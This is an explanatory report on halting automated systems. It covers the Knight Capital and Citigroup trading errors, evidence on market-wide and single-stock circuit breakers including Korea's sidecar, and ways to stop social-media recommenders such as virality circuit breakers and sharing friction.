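Stopping the orders took about 45 minutes. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors were also affected. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

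### Which signal would have caught it?

Several signals were available that morning, and some would have worked much sooner than others.

| Trigger signal | When it could have acted | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| "Power Peg disabled" e-mails | From 8:01, 89 minutes before the open | They were not part of Knight's monitoring |
| Shares traded beyond the size of the parent order | Soon after the first parent order was full | Knight did not compare orders leaving the router with those entering it |
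| Position over $2 million in the account collecting unmatched trades | Probably within seconds | The limit had no link to order entry |
| Order price more than 9.5% from the market | Never, for these orders | The check did not cover orders received before the open for the opening auction |

The e-mails came first, at 8:01, while the market was still closed. A false stop then would have meant some checking and perhaps a late start in the new programme. When C is that small, even weak evidence justifies a halt. But for an automatic rule to work, someone would have had to decide beforehand that this message mattered, and Knight treated it as routine.

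Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones gives the most direct signal, because a router that buys more than its customer asked for is malfunctioning by definition. Such a mismatch rarely has a harmless cause, so the threshold could have been tight.

A halt tied to the account limit could have stopped the trading without anyone identifying the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades accumulated. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together, or about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that average pace, the account would have passed its limit in under a second. The real pace must have varied, and the account also held positions from other sources, so a halt at $2 million might have caused false stops. But at the average pace, a limit 100 times higher would have been reached in about 80 seconds,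 with 3% of the eventual position.

A loss limit would probably have been slower, because the router's own buying pushed prices up and made the shares it had just bought look more valuable until Knight tried to sell them. Knight used a loss limit that shut down trading automatically, but only for certain strategies of one trading group.

### Why having controls was not enough

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for a year, and Knight had controls in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. All of these came before the router. The 212 parent orders passed the controls because there was nothing wrong with them. The router then sent repeated orders for each one, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the market.

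Knight's main risk screen, called PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It had no automated alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to memorize them. It also lagged on very busy days such as 1 August.

Knight's reviews should have found these gaps, but they were too narrow. Before the rule took effect, the compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied. Knight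 paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Kill functionality alone would not have saved Knight either. Cancelling open orders does little while the router keeps sending new ones. Staff needed the authority to disconnect the router before they understood the fault, and clear guidance on when to do so. A throttle like the one in RTS 6 would have stopped the router automatically, but only if it sat after the point where the orders multiplied.

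### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had far more checks in place on 2 May 2022, and many of them worked. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. This created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

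The trader did check the total. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 instead of the index price of about $7,684. It displayed a total of −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The soft warning about the basket's total value, or "wave notional", was set at $100 million but gave no figure. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

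| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries before its trader noticed the wrong position on a risk screen and cancelled the rest of the order at 9:10. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million, and two regulators fined it about £62 million.

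The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket's value, but they applied only to individual stocks. The limit was $2 billion per stock and the average order was about $1.3 billion, so many orders passed even though the basket as a whole was far too large. London had no hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. That limit was nearly 70 times what the London trader meant to sell and less than 1% of what the trader entered, so it could have caught the error with very little risk of a false stop. London adopted the same limit eleven days later. A rule that cancelled the whole basket once several of its orders hit hard blocks would also have worked.

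Citigroup's algorithmic system also suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised this limit from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change afterwards, and in 2022 the system suspended only 8 orders. The FCA found that the 5% limit would have suspended more. Citigroup restored it four days after the incident.

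Human monitoring did almost nothing to stop the orders. The team that normally watched them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and checked newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an e-mail at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

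The execution algorithm itself probably limited the damage most. Unlike Knight's router, it was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received.

### Stopping halfway through a hedge

Practitioners have long had doubts about kill switches. A panel at WatersTechnology's *Waters USA 2014* (2014) debated whether they were more trouble than they were worth. Firms often place orders in pairs, and a common objection is that a halt can create a new risk by stopping one order after the other has been filled. Suppose a program buys $100 million of shares and means to sell $100 million of index futures, a position that gains value when the market falls. If a halt cancels the futures order after the program has bought the shares, the firm holds $100 million of unhedged shares, and a 2% fall in the market costs it $2 million.

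Something similar happened at Citigroup in May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. A client wanted to move its shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price. Both orders exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, which worked as designed and rejected them. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched buying pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

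The objection is a good reason to plan how a program stops, but it does little to justify letting a runaway program continue. A hard block on the whole basket in 2022 would have left Citigroup's trader with $58 million unhedged while retyping the order. A 1% market move in that time would have cost $580,000, far less than the $48 million the firm actually lost.

One answer is to stop the algorithm in stages. ESMA recommends "adequate and gradual procedures" for using a kill function. The European Commission requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions left behind. A firm with a $100 million position limit might halve the program's order size when the position reaches $80 million and block any increase in the position at $100 million. If the position still reached $120 million, because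 prices had moved sharply or the earlier limit had failed, the program would shut down and a person would take over.

In the middle stage, the control rejects orders that would make a position larger and accepts those that would shrink it. At Knight, this would have blocked the faulty orders once the position in each stock reached its limit, while still letting staff sell what the router had bought.

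The control works only if the firm knows its own positions. Knight's position screen was slow and inaccurate that morning, so a control using the same data could have let through the wrong orders. The control must also identify hedges. In the futures example, selling futures opens a new position in one product to reduce the risk in another, and a check applied to each product separately would reject the sale. Citigroup's monitoring system in 2018 did not link the two halves of the client's trade, which is partly why staff re-sent only one of them.

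RTS 6 allows for some of these cases. A firm can submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. A firm can use this process for a hedge if there is time to get approval. When trading is too fast for this, the firm has to decide in advance which orders may still go out after a stop, and it should send them through a different program from the one that failed.

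## Do market-wide and single-stock halts reduce harm?

Halts in single shares probably prevent some extreme price moves. The evidence for halting a whole market is more limited, and researchers disagree about what it shows. In both cases, the exchange stops everyone from trading once prices have moved far enough, without checking for a faulty program, so it also stops investors with good reasons to trade.

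Price moves trigger these halts, but price is only a stand-in for harm. If a company reports a heavy loss, its shares are worth less, and a halt only delays the new price. If the shares fall because of a mistyped order, or because investors fear that others will sell first, a halt gives buyers time to see that the shares are cheap. *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a 2020 ESMA working paper by Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, calls the first kind of movement fundamental and the second transitory. It cites earlier research suggesting that halts work best against transitory swings. A rule based only on the size of a price move can't distinguish between the two.

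### What each market stops

The US and European rows below follow Guillaumie and colleagues, who described the rules as of January 2020. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) gives the rules for the sidecar. Kospi is the index of South Korea's main share market, and Kosdaq is the country's smaller, secondary market.

| Rule | Trigger signal and threshold | What stops | For how long |
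|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide breaker | S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | All share trading | 15 minutes at 7% and at 13%; the rest of the day at 20% |
| US Limit Up-Limit Down | Best prices in one share stay at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share | 5 minutes |
| European volatility interruption | An order in one share would trade outside a set range | Continuous trading in that share, until an auction sets a price | About 4 minutes on most exchanges |
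| Korean circuit breaker, first stage | Kospi falls 8% from the previous close | All trading in Kospi shares | 20 minutes |
| Korean sidecar on Kospi | Futures on the Kospi 200 index move 5% and stay there for one minute | Program orders in the direction of the move | 5 minutes |

The first two levels of the US market-wide breaker apply only before 3:25 p.m. After that, trading continues until the close at 4 p.m. unless the fall reaches 20%.

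Limit Up-Limit Down sets a band around a share's average price over the preceding five minutes. If the average is $40 and the band is 5%, the share can trade between $38 and $42. If the best available prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Because of the 15-second wait, a single bad order need not halt trading. A slow decline does not trigger a halt, because the average falls with the price. A share that lost 1% every five minutes would be 21% down after two hours without reaching the edge of its band.

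European exchanges halt individual securities and have no market-wide breaker. They typically use a dynamic price range, centred on the last trade, to catch sudden jumps, and a static range, centred on the last auction price, to catch a slide that builds up over the day. When an order would trade outside either range, the exchange stops continuous trading and collects orders for an auction. Traders can change or cancel their orders until the auction ends at a random moment. All matched orders then trade at the single price that lets the most shares change hands. If that price is still outside the permitted range, the exchange extends the auction.

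The sidecar comes closest to an automatic stop for algorithms, because it suspends program trading but not other orders. It is meant to keep a sharp move in index futures (contracts whose value follows the index) from spreading to the shares themselves. Suppose futures have fallen 5% and the shares only 3%. A program can buy the cheaper futures and sell the more expensive shares, which pushes the shares down towards the futures. The sidecar blocks program sales for five minutes after such a fall, and program purchases after a sharp rise. Individual investors can still sell their shares, and futures trading continues.

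The trigger, though, doesn't depend on what any one program has done. A halt would stop both a runaway router like Knight's and a pension fund's routine selling program, but a runaway router would keep trading on a quiet day, when nothing triggers a halt.

### How the threat of a halt can lower prices

Investors who think a halt is near have a reason to sell before it comes. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out how this affects prices and compares the results with trading data. A 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang contains the basic version of the model.

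The model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. Nobody panics or has secret information. Investors can borrow to buy more shares, and they can trade at any moment while the market is open. With no halt rule, the share price is an average of what the two groups think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth.

Investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt. Optimists who have borrowed to buy shares could be ruined if bad news arrives then, so they sell shares to repay their loans before trading stops. The pessimists then have to hold more shares than they would like, and they will do so only at a price they consider fair. At the threshold that triggers the halt, the price therefore depends only on the pessimists' valuation, however small their share of the wealth.

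Suppose that trading halts when the price falls to $90, and that pessimists value the share at $90 and optimists at $110. If pessimists hold a tenth of the wealth, the price without the rule would be about $108. With the rule, the price is already at $90 and trading has halted. If pessimists held half the wealth, the price without the rule would be about $100, so the rule would lower it by less. The draft describes it as surprising that the rule disturbs prices most when few investors are pessimistic.

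Optimists foresee this and begin to cut their borrowing before the price reaches the threshold. Their selling lowers the price, which makes a halt more likely and gives them more reason to sell. This feedback is called the magnet effect. In the model, the rule makes almost no difference while the price is far from the threshold. As the price gets closer, the chance of hitting the threshold within a given time rises well above what it would be without the rule.

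In the model, a tight threshold also helps by making very large daily price ranges rarer, almost mechanically, because trading stops. But the price swings more within the day's range, and in the draft the typical day becomes more volatile.

This complicates the choice of a threshold. According to the draft, introducing a breaker changes how people trade, so a regulator who counts the days on which the market fell 5% in years without one can badly underestimate how often a 5% threshold will cause a halt. The base rate in the cost calculation therefore depends partly on the rule itself.

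Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes how the researchers tested the model on individual trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading volume increased and further falls became more likely than rises. This method draws on every day when the market moved towards a threshold, so it doesn't depend on the few days when a halt occurred. The pattern fits the model, but markets usually become more volatile as they fall, with or without a breaker, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern the threshold caused.

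Whether a halt leaves investors worse off depends on why they were trading. An investor who needs to reduce a risk but can't sell during a halt has to keep it, even though someone else might have taken it. An investor who trades on a mistaken belief may be better off for having to stop. The 2017 draft found that a breaker reduces welfare because the trades it prevents share risk. In the 2024 version, the effect on welfare can be negative or positive, depending on how much of the trading shares risk and how much is irrational speculation. A regulator can't easily observe that mix, and it probably changes during a crisis.

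Studies of daily price limits on single shares, several of which Guillaumie and colleagues review, give mixed support to the magnet effect. In Taiwan, prices moved faster as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. In India, trading sped up near the lower limit but not the upper one. A study of the Korea Stock Exchange also found a magnet effect. If fear of being unable to sell fully explained the effect, the lower limit should have the stronger pull in every market, but in Taiwan the evidence was stronger for the upper limit.

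Some exchanges keep their thresholds secret, which makes it harder for traders to rush to sell before a halt. Only about half of the European exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined publish theirs. But buyers may stay away if they can't predict when trading will stop or for how long. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on which effect is larger.

### March 2020

Between 9 and 18 March 2020, the US stock market fell 7% on four days, triggering a market-wide halt each time. Such a halt had happened only once before, on 27 October 1997. The World Federation of Exchanges studied the March 2020 halts and found calmer trading after them and no magnet effect, in which prices move faster toward a threshold as they near it. The federation's members design and operate these halts, so it has an interest in the result, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

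Hui Chen, the 2024 paper's first author, takes a different view in Vereckey's article. He saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold in March 2020, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. He recommends that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price level alone.

The two positions conflict over the magnet effect but are otherwise compatible, because trading can be calmer even after an unnecessary halt. In the terms used earlier, Chen is suggesting that the four halts were false stops, since prices were falling because a pandemic had made companies less valuable, and a 15-minute pause could prevent little harm.

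### Europe's 8,896 halts

Trading halts in single shares are common enough to study in large numbers. Guillaumie and colleagues tracked 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments on European exchanges from April to December 2016 and found 8,896 halts. There were 44 halts in shares on an average day, and more than 1,000 on 24 June, the day after the UK voted to leave the European Union.

For each halt, they compared trading in the minutes before and after. They measured volatility by how widely the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices varied. They also measured the bid-ask spread, the gap between those two prices, which is a cost to anyone who has to trade at once. The table gives the average changes for shares in basis points, or hundredths of 1%.

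| Time before and after the halt | Change in volatility | Change in bid-ask spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | +0.39 (not statistically significant) | +3.44 |
| 5 minutes | −0.36 | +1.84 |
| 10 minutes | −1.70 | +0.79 |

Trading was more expensive after a halt, and it was calmer only after the first few minutes. Both effects were small. The wider spread would have added about €344 to the cost of buying €1 million of shares and selling them again in the first two minutes.

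A halt on the main exchange also affected exchanges that stayed open. Many European shares trade on several exchanges, and when the main one stopped, trading on the others shrank drastically because investors were waiting for its auction to produce a price. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. An investor who needs to sell urgently therefore has less opportunity to do so on another exchange, even though the rules allow it.

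The auctions after halts seem to have been useful. Guillaumie and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about a share's price the auctions resolved, defining uncertainty as the part of the later price change that the earlier trend did not predict. For large companies, the auction after a halt resolved about 30% of this uncertainty, compared with about 12% for ordinary scheduled midday auctions. The four-minute halts in these shares therefore probably helped the market reach a new price.

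The averages leave out many of the cases that matter most. To get clean measurements, the researchers excluded shares that halted again within ten minutes, along with halts near the open and the close, which left fewer than half of the halts. Results were better on 24 June, which they examined separately. After a run of repeated halts, volatility over ten minutes was 24 basis points lower than before the first halt, and spreads were 60 basis points narrower. Halts may work better in a crisis, or the shock of the vote may have been wearing off.

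### Compared with what?

A before-and-after comparison can't show which of these it was. Exchanges halt a share when trading is unusually volatile, and volatile periods tend to end on their own. If one in every twenty ten-minute periods were volatile, at random, and halts had no effect, 19 out of 20 halts would still be followed by a calm period. The comparison would make it look as if the halts had calmed the market. Real volatility comes in bursts, so trading would take longer to settle, but the bias would be in the same direction.

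A magnet effect, in which fear of a halt makes trading more volatile beforehand, would add to the bias, because the halt would appear to calm volatility that it had helped cause.

To measure a halt's effect, a researcher needs to compare the halted share with a similar share that kept trading at a similar moment. Guillaumie and colleagues say they had no such control group. They considered using other companies in the same industry, but a halt in one company's shares also changes trading in its rivals' shares. They couldn't use shares that almost triggered a halt either, because many exchanges do not reveal their thresholds.

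The London Stock Exchange does publish its thresholds. Guillaumie and colleagues review a study in which Brugler and Linton compared London halts with price moves that stopped just short of causing one, such as a 9% move where the threshold was 10%. After a fall large enough to cause a halt, trading in the halted share worked less well. After a rise, there was no significant difference. But Brugler and Linton also concluded that halts help keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. A halt may therefore hurt someone trying to sell the halted share but help people trading other shares.

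Comparing halts with near misses can measure what a halt does once it happens, but not how the existence of the rule changes trading beforehand. A share that falls 9% and recovers has also traded under the threat of a halt, so any magnet effect is present on both sides of the comparison.

Brogaard and Roshak avoided this problem in a study also described in the ESMA paper. The SEC had introduced single-share breakers for different groups of shares at different times, so they could compare how shares with and without breakers behaved as prices fell. They found no magnet effect. Well-informed traders held back some of their orders as a halt approached, because a halt would stop them from trading on what they knew. Extreme price moves became rarer and smaller. This is the best evidence that halts reduce harm, and it applies to single shares.

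Nobody can run the same comparison on a market-wide halt, because it leaves no unaffected shares to compare. Such halts are also rare. The US had them on five days between 1988 and the end of March 2020. Guillaumie and colleagues cite two studies. One found that the 1997 halts did not calm the market and that fewer buyers and sellers had orders waiting the next day. The other found that India's market-wide breaker had benefits that lasted up to three days. Two studies of different markets with different thresholds are weak evidence of what a typical halt does.

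### Two designs that failed

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. Chen and colleagues note that once trading resumed after the pause, the index took seven minutes to fall from the first threshold to the second. On 7 January the index reached both again, and the session lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day.

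China's thresholds were too close together. Once the index had fallen 5% and triggered the first halt, a further drop of only 2.1% would close the market for the day. Investors knew this, so those who needed cash that day had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. In the US, a market that has fallen 7% has to lose another 6.5% to reach the second threshold, and even then trading pauses for only 15 minutes.

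China's first threshold was also tight for a volatile market. Chen argues in Vereckey's article that limits should be wider where prices normally move more, and that China should have set wider limits than the US, but its first threshold was narrower. The episode is the clearest real case of what looks like a magnet effect, though the market was already under stress when the rule began, and some of the selling would have happened anyway.

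The US failure on 24 August 2015 involved single securities. Share prices dropped sharply at the opening, but the S&P 500 fell by less than the 7% needed to trigger the market-wide breaker. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts that day under Limit Up-Limit Down, the single-stock mechanism, across 471 stocks and funds, or nearly three each.

Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds. The price of a fund's own shares normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, some of the underlying shares had halted or had not yet opened. Trading firms could not tell what the funds were worth or hedge a purchase, so many pulled back from trading them. Some funds then fell much further than their holdings, hit their own price bands and halted too. When a fund reopened with few buyers, it could hit its band again.

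Each halt followed the rule correctly, but the rule treated each security separately, even though the price of one depended on being able to trade another. The same could happen with any group of automated systems that use one another's output. Stopping one removes an input that the next one needs, and the next one's readings then look abnormal too.

### Korea's sidecar in 2026

South Korea provides by far the most activity to study. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counts 49 sidecars on Kospi by 23 September, about one every four trading days. There were 26 in all of 2008, during the financial crisis. Kosdaq had 32, compared with 19 in 2008. Kospi had just three in 2025, according to 박 (2026), *"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*, on the Korean news site Newsway.

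Circuit breakers became frequent too. On 6 November, the Kospi fell more than 8% within three minutes of the opening, after a sell-off in US technology shares. *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Herald, 2026) calls the resulting halt the tenth of the year, but *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴* (윤, 2026) calls it the eleventh.

Eleven is probably right, and it appears to cover only Kospi. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counts the 13 July halt as the seventh, and Kospi halted four more times, on 28 July, 29 July, 15 October and 6 November. A second Korea Times report with the same headline counts the 29 July halt as the eighth, so the lower figure seems to omit 28 July. Kosdaq also halted on 15 October, according to Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging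 over 8 pct* (2026), so a count of both markets would be higher.

The sidecar's thresholds date from 2001, and a fixed threshold that is rarely reached in a calm market can be reached often when the market becomes more volatile. Suppose daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5%. A move of at least 5% in either direction would then occur about once in 1,160 trading days, or less than once in four years. If the standard deviation doubled to 3%, such a move would occur about once in 10 trading days. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the true increase is smaller, but it still explains much of the rise from three sidecars in one year to 49 in less than nine months of the next.

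Critics argue that the sidecar no longer does much good. On 28 and 29 July, it stopped program selling early in the day, but the Kospi kept falling until the circuit breaker halted all trading. On 6 November, the circuit breaker came first, at 9:03, and the sidecar followed only at 9:34.

Lee reports further objections to the sidecar. Orders may build up during the five minutes and flood in when program trading resumes. Traders may rush to get their orders in as the market nears the threshold, a magnet effect. Five minutes is also unlikely to change anyone's mind about what shares are worth. An unnamed market official told Lee that frequent use had weakened the sidecar as a safeguard.

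Others think the critics are blaming the sidecar for the state of the market. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that the market had been overheated and that some correction was inevitable. He pointed out that nobody had complained while prices were rising abnormally. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected the sidecar to keep prices up, but it is a weaker defence of the sidecar itself. If the falls were a justified correction, selling programs were moving prices to where they belonged, and many of the sidecars were false stops.

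The exchange defends the sidecar on narrower grounds. 박 reports that the exchange describes the rule as a safety valve that blocks shocks from passing between futures and shares, and says it would improve the rule if necessary. By that standard, a continued fall in the index doesn't prove that the sidecar failed, because people selling shares can push the index down even if the sidecar has completely cut the link with futures. The right test is whether program trading was making the fall worse and whether blocking it for five minutes helped, and neither side has produced that evidence.

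It is hard to tell whether these halts reduce harm because the same trigger covers different kinds of events. Im explains that a 5% move in futures can reflect a real threat to the market, a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, or one large program trade. The response is the same in every case, even when the news is good. The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) reports that on 24 November, Kospi rose more than 5% after Jensen Huang returned to the leadership of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the exchange suspended program buying for five minutes. A day earlier it had suspended program selling. The 5% threshold and the one-minute wait were still in force.

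The US also introduced a sidecar in 1988, after program trading took much of the blame for the previous year's crash, and dropped it in 1999. According to Lee, the SEC had found that trading halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what investors know. In the earlier example, with futures down 5% and shares down 3%, blocking the programs keeps the gap open, and anyone who buys shares during those five minutes may be paying about 2% too much. The same objection applies to market-wide breakers, which the US kept, so the sidecar's benefits were presumably too small to outweigh it.

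Hong Kong uses a milder rule. When an order would move a major share too far from its price five minutes earlier, trading continues for the next five minutes, but only within a set price band. Programs can keep trading, so the price can still respond to news within that band. This is closer to the 10 percent cap on price cuts in the costume shop than to a full stop.

Korea could test whether its sidecar rule works. Futures have to stay more than 5% up or down for a full minute before the sidecar takes effect, so there must be days when they crossed that line and came back after 40 or 50 seconds. Comparing the next half-hour on those days with the half-hour after a sidecar would show whether the suspension calms trading or only delays the price move. The comparison would miss any magnet effect, and moves that reverse within a minute may be milder to begin with. But the two markets had more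 than 80 sidecars by September, which should be enough to try it.

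## How can a recommender be stopped, and on what signal?

A platform can intervene at several levels, from no longer recommending a single post to shutting down the whole recommender. Choosing the signal that triggers a stop is harder, because a feed's logs record what people watched and clicked, which is weak evidence of whether the feed harmed them.

### Where a stop can act

A recommender collects candidates, scores them and ranks them. When someone opens a video app, a cheap first step might pick a thousand videos out of many millions. Models then predict how likely this person is to like each video, comment on it or follow its maker, and the app combines the predictions. In a simple version,

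score = a × P(like) + b × P(comment) + c × P(follow)

where each P is a predicted probability and a, b and c are weights that the company chooses. Meta (2025) describes Instagram's recommender along these lines, with an early ranking that thins out the candidates and a more expensive late ranking for those that remain. Instagram runs more than 1,000 machine-learning models, some of which order comments or choose notifications. X's feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform, according to PPC Land.

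| What stops | Fallback | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One post | The next post in the ranking | Copies of the post keep spreading |
| One topic | The feed without posts that a classifier assigns to the topic | The classifier misses some posts and removes harmless ones |
| One ranking signal | The same ranker without that signal | Predictions may get worse |
| One model version | The previous version | It may have the same fault |
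| The whole ranker | Posts from followed accounts, newest first | Any demotion of harmful posts stops too |

A stop on one topic can leave most of that topic's posts in place. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that removed posts scoring 0.70 or more on a classifier for one category. The category's share of views fell only from 3.6% to 2.9%. A lower cut-off would have removed more of the category, along with more posts that did not belong to it.

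Stopping one ranking signal can change which post ranks first. Suppose the app scores each post by adding the chance of a like to 10 times the chance of a comment. A post showing a street fight, with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment, scores 0.30. A recipe with chances of 15% and 0.5% scores 0.20. If engineers set the comment weight to zero, the recipe ranks higher, with 0.15 against 0.10. Engineers can also remove one of the inputs a model uses to make predictions. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a system that phases out such an input gradually and can restore it at once, without retraining the model.

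A new model version is easiest to stop while it serves only a small share of users, because the operator can send them back to the main model. Some checks come earlier, such as the "Snapshot Validator" that Meta (2024) uses to guard the quality of new snapshots, or saved versions, of its advertising models. Meta warns that if the main model fails, engineers can't "just turn it off".

The usual last resort is a chronological feed. It works reasonably well for people who follow many accounts, but it would leave little to show on a page made up mostly of videos from strangers. Switching to date order also removes a protection, because platforms use ranking to push some harmful posts down as well as to push popular ones up.

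### The virality circuit breaker

The two best-known proposals, both from the summer of 2020, would stop individual posts. Goodman and the policy expert Karen Kornbluh suggested a threshold of 100,000 interactions in 12 hours on Facebook. They looked at the 300 best-performing new posts from public pages over 12-hour periods and set the threshold where interaction counts for the most widely spread posts began to diverge from the rest. This threshold would catch about one post in 10,000.

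Once a post crossed the threshold, Facebook would block further sharing and tell anyone who tried that the post was under review. People could still view it. Human reviewers would then remove the post if it broke the rules and otherwise allow sharing again.

The breaker that Simpson and Conner proposed for coronavirus posts would pause recommendations but not sharing. A paused post would go to the top of the fact-checkers' queue and could carry a warning that nobody had checked it yet. Simpson and Conner acknowledged that the warning might cast doubt on true posts, and asked platforms to test it.

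Goodman and Kornbluh's example was a video that promoted hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19 and got 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours. If one view in 20 led to an interaction, the breaker would have acted at about 2 million views. It would have cut off the sharing that drove the other 18 million, but some of those views would still have happened because the video would have stayed up during the review.

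The trigger measures speed, so many of the posts it stopped would be harmless. That may be tolerable, because a large platform's reviewers could easily handle 100 posts in every million, and a short delay does little damage to most posts, though an evacuation order is an exception. But neither proposal sets a time limit on the review, and holding a news story for three days might do as much damage as deleting it. The trigger would also miss some harmful posts. Goodman and Kornbluh conceded that a threshold of 100,000 was often too high, especially for posts from untrustworthy sites, and that false claims about local voting would need local thresholds.

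In August 2020, Engadget's *Facebook is reportedly testing a 'virality circuit breaker' to stop misinformation* reported that Facebook planned to roll out its own pilot circuit breaker soon. In October, *Facebook's new tool to stop fake news is a game changer* (Roberts, 2020) described the first prominent use of what the company called its "viral content review system". Facebook reduced the distribution of a disputed story about Joe Biden's son while fact-checkers looked into it. Roberts presents this as a decision by the company, so people may have ordered the reduction.

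A spokesperson gave Roberts one other example, an audio post suggesting that activists run over protesters. She did not explain why the system had failed to slow four false election stories then circulating, one with nearly 3 million views. She also gave no figures on how often the system acted, so outsiders can't estimate its rate of false or missed stops. The pilot shows that a platform could build such a breaker, but it provides very little evidence about whether the breaker worked.

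### Does slowing a post improve what people see?

Slowing all sharing may not help. In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) simulated a network in which users either write a new post or share one from their feed. They modeled friction, meaning anything that makes sharing more cumbersome, as a set probability that a share would be blocked. Friction alone reduced the number of posts but did not raise their average quality.

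This result follows largely from how the model works. In the model, users share whatever is most engaging, engagement is unrelated to quality, and friction affects good and bad posts alike. Quality improved only when users who had seen a prompt sometimes learned to choose posts by quality. With a 10% chance of friction and perfect learning, average quality rose by more than a third. Adding more friction did not help, because it also blocked the users who had learned. The University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025), which announced the published version of the study, describes a test with real users as the next step.

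Facebook tested a related idea on real users by showing one group an information screen whenever they tried to share a link about COVID-19 (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022, *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*). Users abandoned 46% of those shares. Their views of confirmed misinformation fell by 5.25%, while their views overall fell by only 0.44%, so confirmed misinformation made up a smaller share of what they saw. The effect partly wore off with repetition. Among people who saw the screen at least ten times, the share of attempts they abandoned dropped by 25 percentage points between the first time and the tenth.

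The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Facebook's screen targeted one risky topic and included information. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, argue more broadly for slowing users down. The model gives reason to expect most of a virality breaker's benefit to come from the review. A pause based on speed alone would improve the mix of true and false posts only if the false ones spread faster, as some earlier research has found.

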